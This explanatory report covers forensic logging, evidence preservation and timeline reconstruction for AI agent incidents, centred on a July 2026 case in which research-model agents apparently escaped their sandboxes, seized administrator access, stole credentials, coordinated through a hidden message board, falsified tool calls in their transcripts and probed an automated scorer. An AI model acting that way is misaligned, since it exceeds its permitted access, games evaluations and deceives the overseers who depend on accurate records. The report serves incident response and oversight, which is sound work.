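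The intruder can still cut off the end of the log, though this is harder than with a plain chain. The intruder can delete entry 3 but cannot write a replacement without A_3, so the valid log has to stop at entry 2, which looks like a crash. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the machine write a closing entry when it shuts down normally, and treat a log without one as suspect. They accept that cryptography cannot prevent deletion and can reveal it only if the machine eventually contacts the server.

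The scheme also depends on erasing every copy of the old keys. A backup or saved image of the machine may still contain one, which is a practical worry for agents because operators often save and restore sandboxes as whole images. An intruder who finds A_2 in an old image can rewrite everything from entry 2 onward.

Anyone who holds A_1 can also forge the whole log. This matters little when a company only wants to protect itself from intruders, but it is a serious problem when the company under investigation runs the trusted server. Later schemes replace the shared key with digital signatures, which outsiders can check without being able to forge them. The company still holds the first signing key, however, so outsiders need early copies of the signed entries to rule out a rewrite.

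### Trees and short proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) addresses that harder case, where the party keeping the log may be dishonest. Its design relies on auditors who challenge that party to prove it has changed nothing.

Their design arranges the hashes in a tree. With four entries, the logger hashes each entry to get a_1, a_2, a_3 and a_4. It then hashes these in pairs to get b_12 = H(a_1 ‖ a_2) and b_34 = H(a_3 ‖ a_4), and hashes those two results together to get a single root, r = H(b_12 ‖ b_34). The logger signs the root and gives it to the auditors.

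To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the logger gives the auditor the entry, a_1 and b_34. The auditor hashes the entry to get a_2, combines it with a_1 to get b_12, combines that with b_34, and compares the result with the signed root. If anyone has changed entry 2 since the signing, the two will not match.

The auditor needs only one hash for each level of the tree, and the number of levels grows very slowly, so a log of 80 million entries needs only 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach report that, at that size, a plain hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a randomly chosen entry was in the log, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The tree also helps with confidentiality, because a developer can prove that one transcript belongs to the original log without handing over the others.

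The logger can also prove that today's log still contains yesterday's. Suppose the shop's log grows to eight entries. To get the new root, the logger joins the old root r to a hash covering entries 5 to 8 and hashes the result. An auditor who kept r can ask for the hash covering entries 5 to 8, recompute the new root and confirm that the first four entries are unchanged. For logs of other lengths, the proof works the same way but takes a few more hashes.

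An auditor who holds a root can therefore detect a change to any entry it covers, and can also detect that the log has been truncated to before that point. Entries added since the last root are not protected in this way. If the logger publishes a root every minute, an intruder may be able to rewrite or remove up to a minute's worth of entries undetected. The deletion of PocketOS's live database took nine seconds, so a whole incident could fall within that gap.

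A dishonest logger could also keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Each version would pass every test, and the auditors would discover this only by comparing roots. If no root ever leaves the company, the company can rebuild the whole tree and sign it again, so the tree gives an outsider no more assurance than a plain chain without an outside copy.

### False entries and missing ones

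All three methods protect an entry once it is written, but they don't verify that it is true. If the shop's agent falsely reports that it only counted rows, and the harness records this, the chain will preserve the false report. OpenAI's agents did falsify parts of their transcripts. An event that nobody logged also leaves no gap in the chain. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows what a reporting scheme captures could design an attack to avoid being reported.

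The remedy is a second record from a system the agent does not control. The database keeps its own log of deletions, and a network gateway can record each request as it leaves the sandbox. If the agent's account and the database's log conflict, the investigator knows that at least one is wrong.

Where the logging software runs therefore matters more than which of the three methods it uses. Once OpenAI's agents had administrator rights on the Artifactory server, they could alter any log kept only on that server. Logs are safer if the harness runs outside the sandbox and immediately sends each entry to a machine that accepts new entries but no edits, under an account the agent has never held. Regularly sending roots or hashes to an outside party then makes it possible to detect changes by that machine's own administrators.

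### Why nobody keeps everything

The amount of data is one obstacle to logging. An agent's harness typically resends the whole context to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), a run of 200 steps sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 80 megabytes for one run and 1.6 terabytes for 20,000 agents.

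Most of the 20 million tokens are repeated text. The harness can store each piece of text once and have later entries refer to it by its hash, which cuts the total to about 200,000 tokens. Text then takes up fairly little space, but screenshots, disk images and the contents of large databases still take up a lot. Pustozerova and colleagues list efficient, tamper-resistant storage as an open research problem.

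Personal data is a harder obstacle, because a full record of context includes the emails, medical questions and customer files that the agent read. European data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need and sometimes to erase what they have, but a tamper-evident log is designed to make erasure detectable. A common compromise is to keep the sensitive text outside the chain and put only its hash in the entry. The hash is computed from the text together with a random number, so that nobody can find a short text, such as a phone number, by trying every possibility. If the organisation later deletes the text and the random number, the chain still verifies and shows that something was there, but an investigator can no longer read it. Crosby and Wallach's trees also let a logger delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else.

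Detailed logs also create a risk that confidential information will be disclosed when an incident is reported. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a system whose incidents must be reported, simply to force such information into the report. They therefore separate what an organisation should keep from what it should disclose. Ezell and colleagues make the same distinction. They put redacted logs in the incident report and make fuller records available to investigators on request.

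Under some contracts, AI developers delete records after a set period or never store them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept commercial customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it. In such cases, a thorough investigation may be impossible unless the customer has kept its own logs.

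Thirty days is a short retention period for this kind of problem. The trail in OpenAI's case began on 8 May, and under a 30-day rule that day's transcript would have been deleted six weeks before the company made the connection with Hugging Face. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the developer extends when an investigation begins, and longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that handle money or have access to users' accounts. They would also restrict who qualifies for zero retention. This seems a sensible compromise, although it requires the developer to guess in advance which uses are risky, and a database clean-up might not have been counted among them.

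Customers may be unable to log a model's reasoning text because the developer may not give it to them. In 2025 OpenAI withheld the raw chain of thought of its reasoning models from customers and offered summaries instead. Customers with zero retention could receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with the next request so that the model could continue from it. Anthropic also returned some of Claude's reasoning as encrypted blocks. One reason developers withhold this text is the risk that competitors will train their own models on it.

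A second model writes the summary of what the first model wrote, and it may leave out the line an investigator needs. Encrypted reasoning is still worth keeping. If the customer logs the encrypted block and its hash, a developer that has kept the key could decrypt the block later, and the hash would show that the customer had not swapped it in the meantime.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act is a rare law that makes logging itself a duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and remote biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles deal with logs:

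- **Article 12** concerns design. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events have to be relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring after the system goes on sale and to overseeing its operation.
- **Article 19** applies to providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name. The text on activeMind.legal requires them to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
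- **Article 26** puts the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds, as Article 19 does, that other law may provide otherwise, in particular data protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. It left the three articles unchanged.

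Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For products in part of Annex I, the Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

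The EU AI Act is vague about what logs must contain. Article 12 sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Technical standards could fill the gap, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

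Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues worry about an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time, so that the records of the first steps have expired before anybody notices. Accidents can also go unnoticed that long. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026 and came to light in August, by which time a log kept for six months would have been deleted.

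The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order some companies to retain data, including those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. The Office can require them to keep whatever data it considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. An order can preserve only the logs that a company has not already deleted.

Most of the incidents of 2026 would probably have fallen outside these rules in any case. A coding agent that tidies a shop's database is not obviously a high-risk system. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents broke out at that stage. Operators of such systems still mostly decide what to log and how long to keep it.

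## Preserving evidence while stopping the system

Logs contain only what someone arranged to record beforehand. When an incident is discovered, other evidence is still in running machines, temporary files and live services, and some of it will disappear within minutes. Responders also have to stop the agent, but the quickest ways to do that, such as switching off or rebuilding machines, can destroy the evidence needed to explain what it did.

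### The established procedure

Digital forensics had an established procedure for this long before AI agents existed. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (RFC 3227; Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) gives its central rule, the order of volatility, which is to collect first whatever will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer, that means the processor's registers and cache, then main memory and the list of running programs, then temporary files, then the disk. Logs on other machines and archived backups can wait.

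Suppose the shop's owner learns of the deleted table while the agent's machine is still running. An employee who follows the guidelines would take these steps:

1. Leave the machine on. Shutting it down erases its memory, and an intruder may have changed the shutdown programs so that they destroy evidence.
2. Write down the time, and how far the machine's clock is from the correct time.
3. Copy the memory, then the temporary files, then the disk, with tools from separate read-only media, because an intruder may have altered the tools on the machine.
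4. Copy the disk bit by bit. Some ordinary copying programs change the recorded time at which each file was last opened.
5. Compute a hash of each copy, so that anyone can check later that it has not changed.
6. Make a second copy and analyse only that one, because analysis changes the files' access times too.

The employee also starts a chain of custody, a record of who found each item, who held or examined it, when, and how it passed from one person to the next. The international standard ISO/IEC 27037, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun count among the field's foundations, covers the identification, collection and preservation of digital evidence. Handlers who follow it also record any change they could not avoid making, and why. Some change is unavoidable on a live machine because the program that copies the memory takes up part of it.

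Investigators interpret evidence after they have collected it. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Grance, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-86, divides forensic work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Examination picks out the relevant material, and analysis draws conclusions from it. Investigators do both on copies of the evidence.

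*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025; NIST SP 800-61 revision 3) replaced a 2012 edition and spreads incident response across six functions of an organisation's security work: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three take place before anything goes wrong. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) applies those three to AI, with rules on who may put new model weights into service and an inventory of datasets, models and prompts. The inventory matters for evidence because responders can't preserve or stop a model that they don't know is running.

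### What disappears first in an agent system

Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order of volatility for AI systems. The table follows their nine levels, from most volatile to most stable.

| Evidence | How it disappears | Who can usually save it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the AI chips, with the model's intermediate calculations | The next request overwrites it | The model's host, with instruments already in place |
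| The context as the model received it | It goes when the request ends, unless someone logs it | Whoever runs the harness or the model |
| Tool calls and network traffic in transit | They pass in an instant | Whoever was already capturing traffic |
| Main memory of the machine running the harness | A restart erases it | The operator |
| Logs of requests and replies | The retention period ends | The operator and the model's host |
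| Retrieval index, the store of documents the agent searches | People add, change and remove documents | The operator |
| Saved tool-call records and the agent's long-term memory | The agent or a clean-up overwrites them | The operator |
| Checkpoints | The developer retires or deletes them | The developer |
| Training data and training records | They are fairly stable | The developer |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the harmed organisation can often reach only the perishable evidence, while the developer usually keeps the durable evidence that could best explain the cause.

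They think current tools mostly can't recover data from the chips' memory. Losing that data matters less if the exact context, the settings and the checkpoint survive, because investigators can repeat nearly the same calculations by running the same checkpoint on the same input, which is impossible if the checkpoint is lost.

Main memory is more accessible, at least when the model runs on a machine the investigator controls. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes capturing the live memory of computers during chats with locally run models, since prompts and temporary settings may never be written to disk. Capturing memory takes preparation, and *AI Investigations* (2026), an early draft of a playbook for agent incidents, advises responders who have never done it not to spend an hour learning how. It recommends that they move on to copying the agent's whole directory before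 somebody cleans it up.

The nine levels have no separate place for containers, the small isolated environments in which many agents run. A container often lasts only as long as one run, and the files the agent wrote there are lost with it. In practice, containers therefore rank close to temporary files in the older order, well above the disk. The attack on Hugging Face came from a swarm of such short-lived sandboxes. Container resets also removed some activity from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later studied.

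A retrieval index lasts longer but keeps changing, so a copy made the next day may no longer contain the misleading text the agent read.

This problem is worse for hosted models, because the customer can't copy them. Once the provider replaces a model, the customer has only transcripts and a version name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and checkable link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. Until providers offer this, an outside investigator usually has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

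### Stopping the agent first, or copying first

The Coalition for Secure AI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including copies of the retrieval index and the model's weights. But its containment measures include resetting an agent's memory and purging its conversation history. These instructions are compatible only if responders make the copies first, and under pressure they may not.

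Copying first can also be too slow. Imaging a large disk may take hours, and OpenAI's agents spread through several of Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day. When an agent is still doing harm, responders should cut off its ability to act before they finish copying, using a method that leaves the evidence in place.

In one respect, agents are easier to stop without losing evidence, because the model can act only through its harness. Halting the harness prevents new tool calls and leaves the container and its files as they were, but it doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started. According to OpenAI, agents had left a script on Hugging Face's workers that fetched new commands every five seconds. An operator can stop such programs by pausing the whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), but only on its own machines. Most virtualisation software can save the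 paused machine's memory to disk.

Revoking stolen credentials destroys little evidence, but it can alert the intruder. Brezinski and Killalea warn that disconnecting a machine from the network can set off a hidden program that wipes it. When Hugging Face revoked credentials on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noticed. The agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote either waited for the service to recover or posted the news on the message board. A different agent might have started deleting data, so an operator that controls both the agents and the credentials should pause the agents before revoking the credentials.

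Leaving evidence in place is also risky. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. An investigator would want those files, but no agent should have been able to read them. Investigators can meet both needs by copying such files to a protected place and then removing the originals.

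### OpenAI's response in July

On 5 July OpenAI sensibly preserved the compromised Artifactory server's storage before switching to a rebuilt server, which was online by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The switch erased the live message board, but some record of the old server evidently survived, since OpenAI dates the first file agents wrote there to 07:59 UTC on 20 April.

Preserving the storage still did not prevent the intrusion. The storage presumably contained the message board, yet the leaders of the response did not know about the board when the evaluations resumed. Collecting evidence first and analysing it later is sound advice, but investigators have to analyse the evidence before deciding whether to restart.

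The response became much broader from 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that evening and blocked new ones the next day. In the first hours of 20 July they terminated six pods (groups of containers) that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Disabling a repository preserves its contents as evidence, but terminating a pod normally discards its memory and temporary files.

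OpenAI also reimaged the worker machines it knew to be compromised, replacing their software with a clean copy, and began rebuilding the cluster with its database and storage. It could no longer trust those machines because the agents had gained full control of a host machine and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any copies of the machines made before the reimaging. The company may well have made some, but if it didn't, any evidence that existed only on those machines is gone.

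OpenAI preserved the files that the agents had stored at an outside service before removing them from public view. The files contained Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations and prompted the responders to contact Hugging Face that day. The responders would have lost these credentials if they had simply deleted the files. In its own inquiry, Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

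OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. An earlier copy would have left less doubt about whether agents had altered the board. Wijk and colleagues think important alterations are unlikely, but they cannot rule them out.

### The model that investigators could not query

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found one more checkpoint from the family still running with little traffic, which shows why an inventory of checkpoints matters. OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

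Wijk and colleagues began their investigation that same week, but they could not prompt the model that had powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered the other 5%.

OpenAI had strong reasons to lock the model at the time. The model's agents had already got past repaired barriers, and OpenAI had no sandbox it could be sure would hold them. Agents had also reached deep into the research network, so the company had to consider whether the weights were safe. Locking also preserves evidence, since a sealed checkpoint can't change through further training.

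The drawback was that the inquiry had to rely on what the model had already done. Transcripts record its behaviour only in the situations that arose. Finding out how it would have behaved with a solvable task or without a message board would take experiments on the model. Some smaller questions also stayed open, such as why the agents went to great lengths to falsify their tool calls yet seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues offer several guesses, including an effect of training, but could not test them on the model concerned. Sol is a poor substitute, because the research model had its own training in persistence and collaboration.

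According to The Decoder, METR holds that a thorough investigation requires running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations. But access to the model would not have been enough here, because the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances.

OpenAI was probably right to lock the model in July, but that does not justify keeping it from investigators indefinitely. Investigators could run it with simulated tools on machines with no network connection. OpenAI already allows for bringing models back one workload at a time in restricted environments. Access can therefore be restored, as long as OpenAI keeps the weights, the keys, and the harness and settings needed to run the model as it ran in July.

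### Losses that other records can repair

Other evidence is lost permanently, including a context that no one logged, the contents of a machine's memory after a restart, and a checkpoint whose last copy is gone. An agent's actions are easier to recover than its reasoning, because most harmful actions involve someone else's computer, which may have kept a record.

Hugging Face's reconstruction depended on such a record. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company says it recovered the agents' actions from their logs on a code sandbox they had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs. The actions begin on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, so the sandbox logs could include preparations that Hugging Face's servers could not have recorded.

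The shop could do the same on a smaller scale. If it lost its transcript, the database host might still have the deletion request, and the model's provider might have the full exchange, including the reasoning text. Both delete records on their own schedules, so AI Investigations recommends sending the provider a preservation request on the first day that names the account and the period and asks for longer retention. The shop should also ask the provider to keep the checkpoint, even if the shop has no right to examine it yet.

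## Rebuilding the sequence of events from incomplete records

Preserved evidence usually consists of separate records that are hard to combine. One machine may have logged only commands, another only their results, and a third may have lost an hour of both. Investigators have to decode these records, put them in order and estimate how much is missing.

Hugging Face and the METR team (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt) published reconstructions of the July 2026 intrusion based on different records. Hugging Face used the traces that the agents' commands had left on servers, while the METR team used OpenAI's transcripts and the agents' messages to one another.

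### Starting from the attacker's commands

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), after its first disclosure. According to extracts on Schneier on Security, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

The main source was the agents' logs from the outside code sandbox, which they had broken into and used as their base. Hugging Face recovered only some of these logs while driving the agents out, so the count of 17,600 actions is a minimum. It matched the logged actions to shell commands, submissions to the test and its own records. Where the sandbox log shows a command and Hugging Face's server shows its effect, records from two machines with different owners support the same event.

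Many of the records were unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords, keys and tokens that investigators found after reproducing the scrambling key. Finding the rest mattered for containment as well as for the timeline, because revoking only the credentials from the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

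Investigators next had to work out which actions had accomplished anything. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, as quoted in the link blog post *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, explains that most actions achieved nothing and that the successful path lay among thousands of failed ones. Even a command that ran without error may have changed nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive request the agents made to the cloud service included a setting that simulates the action without performing it. An investigator who read only the command names would have listed deletions that never happened.

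### Turning entries into messages

Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main message board taken from a storage area holding about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these had names beginning with "zz", a prefix the agents probably chose because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order. Working with an OpenAI researcher, the team examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they were not deliberate communication.

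Entries were often only fragments of messages. The agents wrote their messages in folder names, which have a length limit, so they cut each file they wanted to share into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues looked for names with the same beginning and a running number, put the pieces in order and tried to decode the result. They recovered 4,489 complete files and identified another 1,366 that were incomplete or damaged.

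Fewer than one in ten of the items that agents posted were files, but the files were split into pieces, and those pieces made up 87% of the entries. A chart of raw entries would have made it look as if the agents mostly exchanged files, when they mostly exchanged short messages. The team corrected for this by dividing the weight of each piece by the number of pieces in its file.

The board yielded a little over 70,000 messages and files. The team later built a second database by having a model pick out the most important messages each agent read or wrote in the transcripts. This database contained about 110,000 messages. Some were probably duplicates, but Wijk and colleagues think a larger share were messages the agents had tried and failed to post, for example because they were too long. Because the transcripts also recorded failed attempts, neither count is a simple correction of the other.

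### Estimating when each action happened

The entries on the board had timestamps, but the transcripts had only approximate start and end times. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the times of individual actions with the time and computing power it had. The team therefore knew the order of each agent's own actions, but not whether one agent's action came before another's.

To fill in the times, Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had happened to receive the current time. An agent might run the command that prints the date, or receive a web reply that includes the time the server sent it. Many of these web replies existed only because the agents had internet access they were not supposed to have. The software that collected the times had to reject dates that merely appeared in a document. It checked that each time came from a suitable tool call and fit the order of the transcript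 and its known start and end.

Each accepted time serves as an anchor. Between two anchors, the method assumes that every message in the transcript took equally long, where a message is one action or one piece of reasoning. If message a happened at time t_a and message b at time t_b, the estimated time of a message k between them is:

t_k = t_a + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t_b − t_a)

Suppose the transcript of the shop's agent shows a clock reading of 14:00 at message 10 and 14:10 at message 30. The agent deleted the table at message 20, halfway between them, so the estimated time of the deletion is 14:05. That estimate is exact if each message took 30 seconds.

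Now suppose that one early tool call, which counted the rows of a very large table, took 6 minutes and 50 seconds, and each of the other 19 steps took 10 seconds. The total is still ten minutes. The deletion came after the slow call and nine quick steps, so it happened at 14:08:20, and the estimate is 3 minutes and 20 seconds too early. If the slow call had come after the deletion, the deletion would have happened at 14:01:40 and the estimate would have been too late by the same amount.

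An error of that size can reverse a conclusion. If an employee corrected the configuration file at 14:06, the estimated deletion time of 14:05 would make the old file seem to explain the deletion. The agent actually deleted the table more than two minutes after the correction, so the shop would need a different explanation.

The anchors still limit the error, because the deletion must have happened between 14:00 and 14:10. Anchors several hours apart limit it much less. For messages before the first anchor or after the last, the team estimated times by extending the pace of nearby messages, but only if at least four anchors fitted a straight line well. Otherwise it used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

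Wijk and colleagues tested the method on about 139,000 known times. They removed each one in turn, estimated it from the times around it, and compared the estimate with the known time. The median error was about 12 seconds. 90% of the estimates were off by less than about a minute, 99.8% by no more than five minutes, and the worst by about nine hours.

These results are impressive, but they come from the easier parts of the transcripts. Many of the test cases came from agents that checked the time every few steps, so each had another clock reading close by, and none came from long stretches without a clock. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also obtained the true times of 20 actions from OpenAI. The ten anchors among them were accurate to within a few seconds, and the ten estimates to within a few minutes.

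The second check is more direct, but it covered only ten estimates. Even if one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a sample of that size would contain no bad ones about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). All ten lay between anchors, so the check did not test the beginnings and ends of transcripts, where Wijk and colleagues think some errors may amount to hours.

The estimates are therefore good enough to chart activity by the hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents did something first. In one case, an agent appeared to have tampered with a tool call before the message board existed. Wijk and colleagues now think instead that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event was not tampering.

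Investigators can sometimes work out the order of events without timestamps. An agent can only read a message after another agent has written it, whatever the timestamps show. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) builds a general theory on this principle for computers whose clocks disagree. Wijk and colleagues traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could follow an idea from one agent to the next even where the timestamps were only approximate.

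### Estimating how much is missing

A reconstruction can describe every recorded event accurately and still mislead if the missing records would have changed the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues could not tell from the transcripts alone whether any were missing, because a missing transcript leaves no trace in the others. They therefore compared the transcripts with a second record of the same activity, the message board. They drew messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, this search would succeed for every message.

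The team first did this in early August, with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. Of 100 messages the team drew, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and it could trace only three of those to an author. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the process with 2,000 messages, of which about 300 were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because a search misses some authors, the true share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%.

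The first set therefore contained well under half of the attack's activity, even though OpenAI had chosen it for its connection to the attack. Searching for known steps is a reasonable way to find important evidence quickly, but it favours the parts of an incident that investigators already understand.

After some negotiation over data, the team received a broader set of transcripts in mid-August. OpenAI had selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript contained both the board's location and "zz". The set contained 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The new material changed the findings. For example, the team first learned from it that agents had successfully falsified some tool calls, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of a project, was part of an agent's name.

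The team again drew 100 messages at random, leaving out file fragments as before. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only as far as an agent in the set. It could not find an author for the remaining one.

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty, which an exact 95% confidence interval expresses. Let p be the true share of messages whose authors are in the set. The lower end of the interval is the value of p at which a result of 99 or more would have a probability of only 2.5%:

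100 × p⁹⁹ × (1 − p) + p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025

The lower end is about 94.6%. The upper end is the value of p at which a result of 99 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving 1 − p¹⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives about 99.97%. The table applies the same method to the other samples.

| Transcripts | Messages checked | Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, team's search | 15 about the attack | 3 traced to an author | 4% to 48% |
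| First set, OpenAI's repeat | About 300 about the attack | 25% traced to an author | About 20% to 30% |
| Final set | 100 | 99 traced to an author | 94.6% to nearly 100% |
| Final set | 100 | 93 traced to an exact action | 86% to 97% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a fair reading, although the interval extends slightly below 95%. They estimate that the transcripts record a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts lack part of what their agent did.

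For three of the six partly traced messages, the agent's transcript ended before the message appeared. In one case the gap was about three and a half hours. That message came from a background program the agent had started earlier, so the agent itself may or may not still have been running. A container reset removed other messages from the record.

Resetting an agent to an earlier state erases the recent part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but its posts stay on the board. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that it was seeing messages of its own that it did not remember sending. An investigator with only that transcript would find no record of the agent writing them.

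Wijk and colleagues estimated the loss from resets in a second way. They took the resets whose length they could judge with some confidence, assumed the others were similar, and calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the time the agents ran after finding the board. They believe this overstates the lost activity and put the true figure at 3–4%. To protect OpenAI's intellectual property, the report omits the reasons for the reduction and the method for measuring a reset's length. The lower figure is consistent with the message tracing, but outsiders cannot check the reduction.

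The tracing also involved judgment. An AI agent did the searching, with instructions to try again creatively whenever it failed to find an author. Retrying helps avoid missed matches, but it could also encourage weak ones. This risk is small for the 93 messages the agent matched to a specific tool call, and greater for those it assigned to an author by name and content.

A larger problem is that every sampled message came from the main board, and OpenAI had selected the final transcripts because they mentioned that board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the sample and the transcripts, and the tracing would still have found 99 of 100 authors. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through Artifactory, and the team's searches suggest that channels elsewhere carried only a small minority.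 Investigators could run a more independent test by drawing 100 of the 17,600 actions on Hugging Face's list and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

### Comparing the two accounts

The two reconstructions agree on the outline of the attack. In noze's daily counts, taken from Hugging Face's timeline, the agents' actions rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, and fell to 1,130 on 13 July. The rate of messages on the agents' board also peaked on 11 July. Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered came after that. Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts that the agents lost access at that time.

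This agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement between Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI, who both date the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server to 11 July. Those two accounts draw on the same company's records, so a fault in the records could appear in both, whereas Hugging Face's servers and the outside sandbox kept their own logs.

Anyone comparing accounts this way first has to convert the times to one time zone. Hugging Face's earliest recovered action took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was the evening of 8 July in California, so two accurate logs could give it different dates.

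The accounts differ more in how they interpret the events. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", while the transcripts show about 700 agents taking part. Hugging Face also believed the intrusion was meant to steal solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, and many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The five datasets the agents opened seem to have held challenges and solutions from such tests, which fits either purpose. Commands show which files an agent opened, but the second interpretation also required the agents' reasoning text.

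### AI models as readers of evidence

Neither team could have read its evidence unaided. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 at that length would take more than 30 working years.

Hugging Face gave its log to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real effects from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. It had first tried leading commercial models through their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the timeline names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the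 models that refused.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model ran on the company's own machines, so the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, never left them. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) recommends that other companies install such a model before an incident, because choosing, installing and testing one during an attack would take time that responders do not have.

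Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle inside OpenAI. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyberattack filters. They call that version crucial for their work. A victim without a relationship with the developer would probably find it harder to get one.

The team used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. (API credits pay for use of a model through its developer's servers.) OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

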